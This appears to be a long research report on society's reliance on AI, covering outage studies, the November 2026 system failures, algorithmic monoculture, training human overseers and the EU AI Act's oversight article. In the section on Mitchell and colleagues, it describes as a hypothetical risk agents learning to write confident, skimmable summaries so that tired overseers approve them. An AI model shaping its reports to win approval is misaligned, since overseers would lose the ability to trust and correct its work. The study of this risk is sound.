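*AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of AI outages against records of automated trading on a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions. Existing trading programs kept trading during AI outages, but people released fewer new ones in the first days, and releases rebounded on the third day. The drop remained after the study accounted for cloud failures on the same days, which could have slowed releases directly.

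A finished program doesn't need the AI system that helped write it. Much of today's reliance on AI is of this kind, so an outage delays new work while existing systems keep running. But if a business has an agent answer its customers or approve its payments, an outage would interrupt that work, because it needs the AI every time. As companies move from using AI to write software to having AI do the work itself, we should expect outages of the same length to do more damage.

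We know less about losses that last for days. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban late that month. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by programmers in Italy with that of programmers in Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days of the ban. They found no systematic change in experienced programmers' overall output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, perhaps because ChatGPT's code was often wrong at the time.

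Italy's ChatGPT ban was a weak test of losing AI, because programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and could get round the block with software that hid their location. ChatGPT was also only four months old, and few people had built their jobs around it. Investors seem to have been more worried than the programmers' output would justify. Shares of the Italian firms most exposed to generative AI did about 8.7% worse during the ban than those of similar European firms, according to Mirova's summary of a study by Bertomeu and colleagues.

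In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four working days. The ten people in the final sample included students, a junior developer and an English teacher. They wrote diary entries whenever they felt the urge to use a language model.

Participants mostly coped by putting tasks off until the study ended, dropping some altogether, and accepting lower standards. One graduate student stopped polishing emails to a professor. Searching the web felt slow, and several people underestimated how long their work would take. Some asked other people for help, which they had avoided because it felt like a burden on them, and two found this more helpful than the AI.

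Some of the work had no fallback. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. The study was limited because people could join in a quiet week and knew exactly when the AI would return. Ten volunteers are also too few to establish how common any of these reactions is. Postponing work is a good response to a short outage, but it would not have worked for a month.

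### The failures of November 2026

In November 2026 several large computer systems failed within a week. Although the failures began outside AI services, they give a better idea of what happens when a great many people lose something they rely on.

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, failed on November 12. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it was offline for nearly a day and that 450 million users lost access to their inboxes. The loss did not last that long for everyone. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) puts the downtime at just under a day for some customers. *Microsoft 365 Outage* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft was still working through a backlog of messages more than 30 hours after it began investigating. However, *Microsoft 365 outage* (Office Watch, 2026) says that no email was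 lost.

Microsoft (2026) reported on November 20 that a hidden defect in Windows had made the servers that pass traffic to Exchange Online stop responding under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its daily peak. As servers failed, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that a Microsoft executive called the incident a "cascading failure". It also affected Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, so some users lost AI because of a fault in the email system.

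The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off across the country. A new router in Arkansas had disrupted radio communications and radar data. King (2026), in *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop*, explains that the router was set up wrongly and flooded slower, older equipment with data. Deutscher counted more than 12,000 cancelled flights, while Mark Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives a figure of nearly 20,000. Miller and Williams (2026), in *FAA ground stop aftermath cancels thousands of Saturday flights*, report the transportation secretary's statement that air traffic operations had fully resumed by Saturday.

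Other failures were smaller or less well explained. Some applications used by United Airlines pilots went down for 30 minutes, which affected fewer than 150 flights. A classified network at the National Security Agency went down on November 17, and officials did not say why or for how long. Apple and several banks had problems too.

### Did AI cause the November failures?

US officials and Microsoft said there was no evidence that AI had caused the disruptions, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Officials also ruled out cyberattacks.

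AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages by finding security flaws that companies then had to patch. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said authorities believed the outages happened because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. Deutscher links the increase to AI, which has found thousands of flaws in recent months. Each fix might break something, especially if engineers have had little time to test it.

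The explanation is plausible, but it does not closely fit the two best-documented cases. The FAA was installing a router, and officials blamed ageing infrastructure, according to CBS News' *Travelers stranded and thousands of flights canceled after FAA ground stop*. In its report, Microsoft mentions planned maintenance, which might include patching, but mainly blames the hidden defect. Clayton may have known more about the other failures.

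Allen (2026), an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, blames AI more directly for the outages in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*. Allen argues that executives are cutting staff and relying on AI to write code while engineers become less sharp, and admits to having approved code that deserved a closer look.

The studies of software companies are good evidence that people now review code less closely, but nobody has traced any of the November failures to code that AI wrote. To test Allen's claim, we would need to know whether AI-written changes cause more outages than human ones, and only the companies have the records. They also have a reason to play down AI's part, so Microsoft's denial is some evidence but doesn't settle the matter. It is also unclear whether November was unusual. Large systems fail every month, and after two major failures in two days, journalists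 report small ones that they would normally ignore.

### Many users making the same mistake

When many institutions use the same model, they can also all accept the same wrong answer without noticing. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, a good applicant who applies to all ten has one chance in 10 billion of being rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 10%. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so no employer would notice the problem by looking at its own hiring.

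Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for this reliance on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can do harm even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same candidates, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with an algorithm available to both. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking and so share its mistakes, whereas their interviewers would make mistakes independently.

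To see how this can go wrong, take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0 to a firm. The correct ranking is the most likely one. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 0.5 for the interviewers and 0.46 for the algorithm. The interviewers then put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. On average, the firms' hires are worth:

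| Method | Firm A's hire | Firm B's hire |
|---|---|---|
| Both use interviewers | 1.241 | 1.241 |
| A uses the algorithm, B uses interviewers | 1.277 | 1.229 |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 | 1.236 |

Each firm gets better hires with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, both do slightly worse than if neither had. The firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own interviewers would have judged the candidates independently and might have spotted a good one whom the algorithm had ranked too low.

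The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and a slightly better algorithm removes it. With a factor of 0.44 instead of 0.46, both firms are better off using the algorithm. So the theory is no reason to avoid a shared model that is much more accurate than people. It applies best where AI is only a little better than the person it replaces.

Tests on real systems support part of the worry. Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, found that models trained on the same data tended to fail the same people. Building on the same underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. Toups and colleagues (2023) examined commercial AI services for text, speech and images, and found more cases that every service got wrong than chance would explain. Improvements to individual services rarely fixed those cases. These systems were older and simpler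 than today's chatbots, but language models also share errors, as described earlier.

Monoculture also has some advantages. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* extends the theory to markets with many employers. It finds that a shared algorithm gives employers worse applicants on average but gets more applicants into the job they most wanted. A shared mistake is also easier to fix. If a thousand law firms use one model that misreads a certain clause, the supplier can correct it for all of them, but only if somebody notices the mistake and reports it. A thousand junior lawyers who misread the clause independently would each have to learn about it separately.

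### What financial regulators worry about

Financial regulators have thought about shared suppliers more than most, because banks that make the same mistake can get into trouble together. If 1,000 lenders each have a 1% chance of badly misjudging a type of loan, and they judge independently, about ten will get it wrong and the other 990 can carry on lending. If they all rely on the same model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. The average is ten either way, but an economy can survive ten failing lenders much more easily than a thousand.

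The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, warned in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that financial firms depend on a small number of AI and cloud suppliers. It also warned that widespread use of similar models and data could make firms trade and lend in the same way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (2025) similarly warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks.

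In a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the AI model providers named, and the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named. So a bank that chooses a different model from its competitors may still run it in the same data centres.

So far, evidence from share prices is more reassuring than these warnings. Cheng and colleagues found that trading with ChatGPT's help made prices more informative in the long run. We would expect the opposite if most investors had been repeating the same errors. However, the study's data cannot include the rare event the regulators worry about, in which a popular model gets something important wrong.

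### What fallback capacity looks like

Hospitals have some of the most developed fallback procedures, because their electronic records fail from time to time and patients can't wait. When the records go down, nurses look up medicines on a computer that keeps a recent copy. Doctors write orders on paper forms, which are carried to the laboratory and the pharmacy. Staff type everything into the system afterwards. The US government's SAFER guides advise hospitals to keep enough paper forms for at least eight hours and to hold regular drills.

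The forms in this procedure are useless without a recent copy of the patient's record, and both are useless if the younger nurses have never worked on paper. An office that loses its AI assistant likewise needs its contracts and past correspondence stored somewhere it can reach, instructions for doing the work by hand, and somebody who can follow them. The Finnish accounting firm had staff, but they had neither the instructions nor the knowledge to do the work by hand.

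Tauschek recommends deciding in advance what each service should do when its AI model is unavailable. Some work can wait in a queue, some can go to a smaller model, and some has to go back to people. A company should also test its second supplier on real tasks, because an instruction that works well with one model may work badly with another. It should keep drafts and unfinished work outside the AI supplier's systems.

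A model on the user's own computer protects against most of the shared failures described above. Notebookcheck points out that some models now run on ordinary devices without an internet connection, though they are not as good as the large ones. Local models would also help during a long loss of service, because a supplier that goes bankrupt or withdraws its product cannot easily take back a model people have already downloaded. However, because these models are weaker, they probably make more mistakes.

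Even if staff keep all their skills, there may be too few of them to do the work without AI. If AI lets ten people do the work of thirty, they can do only a third of it without AI, so a good plan lists which work to set aside. A hospital might write up emergency cases by hand and leave routine letters until later.

### Is "unable to function" right?

The evidence is clearly against the claim for losses of a few hours. Three of the most widely used AI services had trouble on the working morning of September 3, and reports describe disrupted access to chatbots and coding tools but no failure of any essential service. Most investors kept trading during ChatGPT outages, and releases of new trading programs recovered within days on the blockchain that *AIDA* studied.

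The November failures were more serious and more expensive. Thousands of people missed weddings, funerals or business meetings because their flights were cancelled, and a flight the next day could not make up for that. But the FAA's fallback kept people safe. When controllers could not rely on their radar and radios, they kept planes on the ground. Many uses of AI, such as drafting contracts or writing software, can also stop safely for a day, which makes an outage much less dangerous than it would be in a system that has to keep going.

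Nobody has yet lost all the leading AI services for weeks. The nearest comparison is probably with ransomware attacks on hospitals. In May 2021 such an attack hit Ireland's public health service, and staff across the country went back to pen and paper. Hospitals cancelled many appointments but kept treating patients, and restoring all the servers took four months.

The harm in such cases can be severe. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023). The hospitals kept working, but less well, and some patients died as a result. The number of patients treated fell by roughly a fifth in the first week and recovered within about three weeks. Among Medicare patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100.

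Losing AI today would be milder than such an attack in one respect, because a hospital would still have its records, laboratory results and phones. But it could be worse in another, because an American hospital under attack can send patients to the next town, which helps much less if the next town has lost the same AI system. The Irish case is more reassuring on this point because it affected a whole country, but Ireland's doctors and nurses still knew how to work without the computers.

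Long losses also cause problems that short ones don't, because tasks have different deadlines. A company that loses AI for a morning has some late emails. After two weeks, it may have missed a payroll, a tax filing and a court date, and the people who could help are busy with their own backlog. We therefore can't predict much about the third week from the first few hours.

The likelihood of such a loss depends on its cause. Engineers usually fix a technical fault within a day. A ban, a war, or the discovery of a dangerous flaw in a widely used model could cut off access for much longer, though several of these would affect only some countries or suppliers. Losing all AI systems at once for weeks seems unlikely, because competing companies operate in more than one country and people can run some models themselves. Having to use worse systems because the best ones are unavailable is a good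 deal more likely, and users could prepare for this fairly easily by working with worse systems for a week.

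## Training and testing people to oversee AI

Overseeing an AI system is a skill that people can learn and be tested on. A good overseer knows the subject and where the system tends to fail, chooses what to check, checks it against an independent source, and acts on any doubt that remains. A weakness in any of these can let an error through. A nurse who knows the right dose will not catch a wrong one without looking at it, and a junior clerk may spot a mistake but say nothing because the AI is usually right.

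Expertise helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* details the mammogram study mentioned earlier, in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced readers rated 80% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced readers 82%. When it was wrong, the figures were 20% and 46%. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases where the AI was right would have seen almost no difference between the two groups.

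A smaller simulation is consistent with this. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the odds of automation bias among the more senior radiology residents were about a tenth of those among the junior residents. The study had only 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Knowledge also helps little if the output is too hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to the AI more when its answers are harder to confirm independently. The AI's own explanation is a poor substitute for an independent source because, according to the same review, explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and occasionally make people trust wrong advice more.

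### A check from start to finish

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to draft a brief for a supplier whose customer has not paid. The eight-page draft claims $48,000 and cites 12 cases.

Before reading the brief, the lawyer spends ten minutes with the file and writes down what it should contain. The list includes the three unpaid invoices and two arguments from an earlier filing: that the customer accepted the goods and that the customer complained too late.

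The lawyer then decides what to check. Besides inventing or misdescribing cases, AI drafts may rely on decisions that courts have since set aside, as Hicks points out. Looking up a citation takes seconds, so the lawyer looks up all 12. One has no match, and a search by name and court finds nothing either, so the lawyer deletes it. The lawyer then runs the remaining 11 through a citator, a service that shows how later courts have treated a case. This is also quick, and it shows that a higher court has overturned one of them.

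Reading a case takes about half an hour, so the lawyer reads only the four on which the argument depends. Three support the draft. The draft cites the fourth to show that the customer complained too late, but the court in that case ruled for the customer. The draft may also misdescribe one of the six cases the lawyer doesn't read, but it cites those for points that nobody disputes, so a mistake there would be embarrassing but wouldn't defeat the argument.

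The lawyer checks the figures against the invoices, which are for $12,500, $14,000 and $19,500. They add up to $46,000, not the $48,000 the assistant gave. Asking the assistant to confirm its total would not have been an independent check.

The lawyer now compares the draft with the list and sees that the draft leaves out the argument that the customer accepted the goods. Someone who had read only the draft would probably not have noticed.

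The lawyer's remaining doubt is about the draft's claim that the customer admitted the debt in an email, which the lawyer remembers as vaguer. It is late, and the lawyer thinks the sentence is probably fine, but looks for the email anyway. In it, the customer had only promised to look into the invoices, so the lawyer has to remove the sentence. The whole check takes about three hours, most of it spent reading the four cases.

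### Measuring the skill

To measure how well somebody checks, we need to know where the errors are. The usual method is to seed errors in the work and count how many the reviewer flags. The test should also count false alarms, which are sound passages that the reviewer flags as wrong. Suppose we give several reviewers the same 100 passages, 10 of which contain a seeded error:

| Reviewer | Errors flagged | Sound passages flagged | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
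|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 8 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 80% | 10% |
| Reads carefully but rarely objects | 5 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 50% | 2% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose 10 of 100 passages contain errors. A reviewer who rejects all 100 has a perfect catch rate but shows no skill, because someone else still has to find the 10 errors. A careful reader flags 17 passages, 8 of which contain errors, and a colleague could check those 17 quickly.

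Psychologists separate a person's ability to tell right from wrong from their readiness to object. They measure ability with a quantity called d′:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The careful reader scores 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. The reviewer who rarely objects scores about 2.0, so the two are almost equally good at telling errors from correct work, although the careful reader catches far more errors. Anyone whose two rates are the same, such as the coin-tosser, scores zero.

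Reviewers may miss an error because they can't recognise it or because they are reluctant to report it, and the remedies differ. The first group needs to learn more about the subject, while the second may only need to hear that objecting is welcome. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on searching for rare things in images. When targets became rare, people grew much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to recognise one did not reliably change. If checking text works similarly, reviewers miss rare AI errors mainly because they have come to expect none.

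A short test gives only a rough estimate of how well someone catches errors. If someone catches 8 of 10 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 44% to 97%. If they catch 80 of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%.

Many organisations instead track how often reviewers overrule the AI, which doesn't require planting errors. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, treats a rate below 5% as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but notes that the AI may just be accurate. A perfect reviewer would overrule an AI that is wrong 2% of the time in only 2% of cases, which is below that threshold.

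### Fake threats in airport screening

Airports have the most experience with planting errors for people to find. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about industrial inspectors and people who monitor radar.

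Airport screening software adds a fake threat to the images of 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who catch too few of the fakes. Anyone who plants errors in documents to test reviewers also needs to remove them afterward, since a missed one could end up in the final version.

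These scores predict how well screeners catch real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fakes had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test than an average screener, which would mean catching about 85% of the items.

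It took about 100 fakes per screener before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. This share is called the reliability, r. With k times as many fakes, it becomes

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

so doubling the number raises it from 0.70 to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for anyone's job. By the last half-year, screeners were catching over 90% of the fakes and their scores had bunched together, so a reliability of 0.8 would have taken 324 fakes each.

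A firm would find it hard to test each reviewer on 100 seeded errors. The airport put fakes in 2.9% of bags. At that rate, a reviewer who reads 20 AI drafts a day would need more than eight months to see 100 errors, and the firm might have replaced its AI system by then. The firm could seed errors more often, or pool the results to measure a team instead of a person.

Fake threats are also easier to catch than real ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, for example because the software had put a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. So a screener who catches 90% of the fakes probably catches a smaller share of real threats. Someone who plants mistakes in AI drafts could avoid much of this problem by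 reusing mistakes that the AI system really made.

Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not record these rejections separately. A high score could therefore mean that a screener is perceptive or only that they reject many bags. Screeners may also wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when the system reports that no fake is present.

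### Does seeding make people better?

Seeding could also improve detection, because it makes errors less rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched screens of letters for a T or an O. Only one screen in ten contained either. In some blocks, the researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target. In one experiment, 80% of these extra screens had the same letter, and the students caught that letter 79% of the time, compared with 71% without the extra screens. For the other letter, the rate rose only from 67% to 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. False alarms stayed below 2%.

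Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that people looked more at shapes resembling the letter that the extra screens usually contained. This suggests that seeding mostly teaches people to look for whatever is seeded. A law firm that seeded only invented cases would probably make its reviewers better at finding invented cases, but not much better at noticing when the AI had misdescribed a real one.

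The evidence from real work is thinner. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection came to detect more threats than airports that had not, and screeners found the job more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways, and performance data from the system are classified. The US government has not always made good use of these data. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which found that airports' results were incomplete because of incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploads. GAO recommended complete reporting by airports and national analysis of the data.

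*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets into a screening task did not improve sensitivity over double screening. This is a demanding comparison, since a second reader is a strong check, but it suggests that an organisation that can afford a second reader should not expect inserted targets to work better.

### What Mitchell and colleagues propose

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in the output of AI agents too, and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They base this and many other proposals on the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who supervise agents lose the attention, critical judgement and subject knowledge that supervision requires.

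They also describe how the problem could get worse over time. A tired overseer approves plans quickly, especially if the summary is confident and easy to skim. If the developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the next version on them, the agent will produce more summaries of that kind, and overseers will look even less closely. They present this as a risk rather than something they have observed, and it arises only if developers use approvals without checking them against anything else.

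The evidence that people lose attention is stronger than the evidence that they lose skill. People watching a quiet display become less attentive within half an hour, and users of AI agents report approving requests without reading them properly. The evidence that experienced people lose skill is mixed, with colonoscopy studies reaching conflicting results, and it does not come from people who supervise agents.

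Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. This is a good point, but people may still adapt somewhat, perhaps by learning which kinds of request deserve a close look.

Their requests to developers mostly concern the point at which a user makes a decision. The software should have users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, and let them choose whether to see it at all. When the stakes are high, it should ask users what evidence would change their minds. Developers should also limit what an agent may do without approval, group related actions so that users can review them together, and automate checks that need no judgement.

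Organisations that use AI agents should have staff regularly work without AI, train them to evaluate output critically and notice their own fatigue, and enforce breaks and rotation. Overseers should know the subject, have no stake in approving the output and face no targets that reward speed. Organisations can also watch for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well. For example, a reviewer could leave a document open for ten minutes without reading it.

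Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these proposals, but other researchers have tested some of them or something close.

### Answering first and slowing down

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make users think before accepting a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to consider why it might be wrong than when they saw only an explanation. But people often found the designs that were most effective at reducing overreliance frustrating, complex or cumbersome.

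*Who Does What?* (2026) cites a study of steps meant to protect people from hallucinations, such as reading the material first or forming their own view, and reports that forcing people to take such steps may worsen automation bias. One possible reason is that people who have completed an extra step feel they have already done their checking.

Making people pause seems to do little on its own. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, which included forcing slower responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. People who expect to find nothing may just wait for the pause to end. A pause should work better with a specific task, such as opening the source.

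### Feedback on misses

When Shaw and Nave gave people both payment and feedback on how they did, people rejected a chatbot's wrong advice twice as often. But the chatbot was wrong half the time, so the feedback often revealed errors. When errors are rare, feedback on every answer mostly confirms that nothing was wrong.

In Caruso and colleagues' pooled studies, people who got feedback after every image were more reluctant to report rare targets. The researchers suggest that the constant confirmation teaches people to expect no target. The result is tentative because it compares studies that may have differed in other ways, and small studies tended to report larger effects.

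It would therefore make sense to tell reviewers about the seeded errors they missed, instead of congratulating them on every sound draft they accept. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, students who received feedback on the extra screens caught 75% of the targets, while those who did not caught 68%. But the gap was not reliably larger in the blocks with the extra screens, so part of it may have existed from the start.

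### Teaching people where AI fails

General warnings do not seem to work. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. It also cites a study in which warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it but did not stop specific false statements from influencing them.

Longer courses also do not fully protect people from faulty AI advice. All the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken a course on using AI, yet those who received some faulty advice did worse than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

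Lessons about a model's specific errors are more promising. Mozannar and colleagues taught people which kinds of question a language model tends to get wrong, but the lessons did not improve people's accuracy when they answered multiple-choice questions with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), who followed up this experiment in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may rightly distrust the model's answer and still not know the right one.

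Researchers gave 20 people the same kind of lesson and asked them before and after whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 people were better at predicting when the model would fail. The gain averaged 20 percentage points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it.

The lessons also made participants worse at anticipating the model's failures on some subjects. On questions about moral scenarios, they anticipated failures 64% of the time before the lesson but only 12% afterwards, apparently because they matched these questions to descriptions that did not fit. Participants also saw the same questions twice, and there was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions again.

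Teaching people which types of question a model tends to get wrong may become less useful as AI improves. Stringham and colleagues considered a type of question worth teaching if the model got at least a third of its answers wrong. Among 4,900 school mathematics problems, five types met this standard for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 38% of its errors. Only one type did for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11% of that model's errors. If a model's errors are scattered, no short list of its weaknesses will cover most of them. A new model may also have different weaknesses, so somebody has to keep the list up to date.

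### Breaks, rotation and practice without AI

Airport screeners in the European Union may inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for research on security screening, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to catch a smaller share of fake threats after ten minutes. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. Reading AI drafts is more varied than inspecting X-ray images, so the right time limit for office workers is probably longer.

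Regular practice on known examples does help screeners. Schwaninger and Wales found that their performance improved after a year of computer-based training that adjusts its difficulty to the learner. American screeners must also complete 40 hours in a classroom, 60 hours on the job and a certification test before they start, according to GAO's *Aviation Security*, and then train every year. Few people who check AI output at work have to complete comparable training.

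There is a good rationale for practising without AI, but very little direct evidence that it works. ThinkTech recommends that staff work manually for one day a month or on a fixed share of cases, and that once a quarter they handle the full workload with the AI switched off. It points out that aviation regulators recommend manual practice for pilots. No trial seems to have tested whether such a schedule keeps people able to catch AI errors. The quarterly exercise is still useful because it shows whether the organisation could keep working during an outage.

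What people practise probably matters more than how many days they spend practising. The airline pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had more trouble recognising a failed instrument than controlling the aircraft by hand. An accountant on a day of manual practice would do better to work out how an unusual transaction should appear in the accounts, and then compare the result with the AI's, than to type figures into a spreadsheet.

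Several of Mitchell and colleagues' other proposals remain untested on people who supervise agents. Two of these are new: tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and checking whether an agent's reports become smoother as its overseer tires. Researchers have studied planted errors, breaks and having people answer before they see the AI's answer, but mainly with screeners, students and users of simpler AI systems. Those studies are reasonable grounds for trying these methods with people who supervise agents, but how much the methods would help them is unknown.

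### Costs and limits

If AI doubles what a person gets done, working without it for one of the 21 working days in a month reduces that month's output by only about 2.4%. The loss cannot exceed 4.8% (one day in 21), however large AI's advantage is.

Lower quality of care may be a more serious concern. The randomised trials of colonoscopy suggest that AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points. If so, a clinic that switched it off for 100 patients so that its doctors could practise might find adenomas in eight fewer of them. Doctors could avoid this by practising on recordings of past examinations, or by working unaided first and then turning the AI on before the patient leaves.

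Friction takes time with every use, and people who dislike it may find ways around it. If a program makes employees write a reason for each approval, they will soon write "looks fine" for many of them. So it makes sense to reserve friction for decisions that could do real damage, such as sending a payment or deleting records.

Training cannot help enough if there is too much to read. Suppose an agent writes 6,000 lines of code a day and a careful reviewer can read 300 lines an hour. Reading a day's code takes 20 hours, or almost 17 if training makes the reviewer 20% faster. The company must make the agent write less, hire more reviewers, rely on automatic tests or leave some of the code unread. If it leaves some unread, it should at least choose which parts, instead of having one reviewer skim everything.

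Training also has limits when the overseer doesn't understand the AI's output. A lawyer can learn in an afternoon to check citations, but not to check an engineering calculation of whether a bridge will stand. A lawyer asked to approve that calculation should refuse and find an engineer. Overseers are unlikely to do this if their employer treats every refusal as a delay.

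## What the law asks of human overseers

Employers can decide how much to spend on training and testing overseers, unless the law sets a minimum. The European Union has gone further than most governments in setting one. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, assess borrowers or help keep medical devices safe. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The assistant that the office worker asked about a contract clause was almost certainly not high-risk.

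The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, can decide for itself that a system in one of these fields is not high-risk, for example because the system only supports a human decision. Laux and Ruschemeier object that such a system may still sway the person who decides, and that no authority reviews the provider's assessment before launch.

### Article 14, clause by clause

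Paragraph 1 of Article 14, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 says the purpose is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it, called the deployer.

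Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- (b) stay aware that they may rely on its output too much
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or ignore, override or reverse its output
- (e) interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

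An override option is easy to add, but a stop button takes more thought because an agent that halts halfway through a batch of payments could leave the accounts in a mess. Both help only someone who has noticed that something is wrong, and a silent failure gives no sign of that.

Clause (b) names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They also point out that the clause only requires providers to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias. It does not require that overseers make fewer errors. A provider might conclude that a notice in the manual is enough, although the trial of ChatGPT's warning suggests that such notices do very little. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because paragraph 1 requires effective oversight, providers should have to take steps that reduce the bias. Courts have had no chance to decide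 this because Article 14 does not apply yet.

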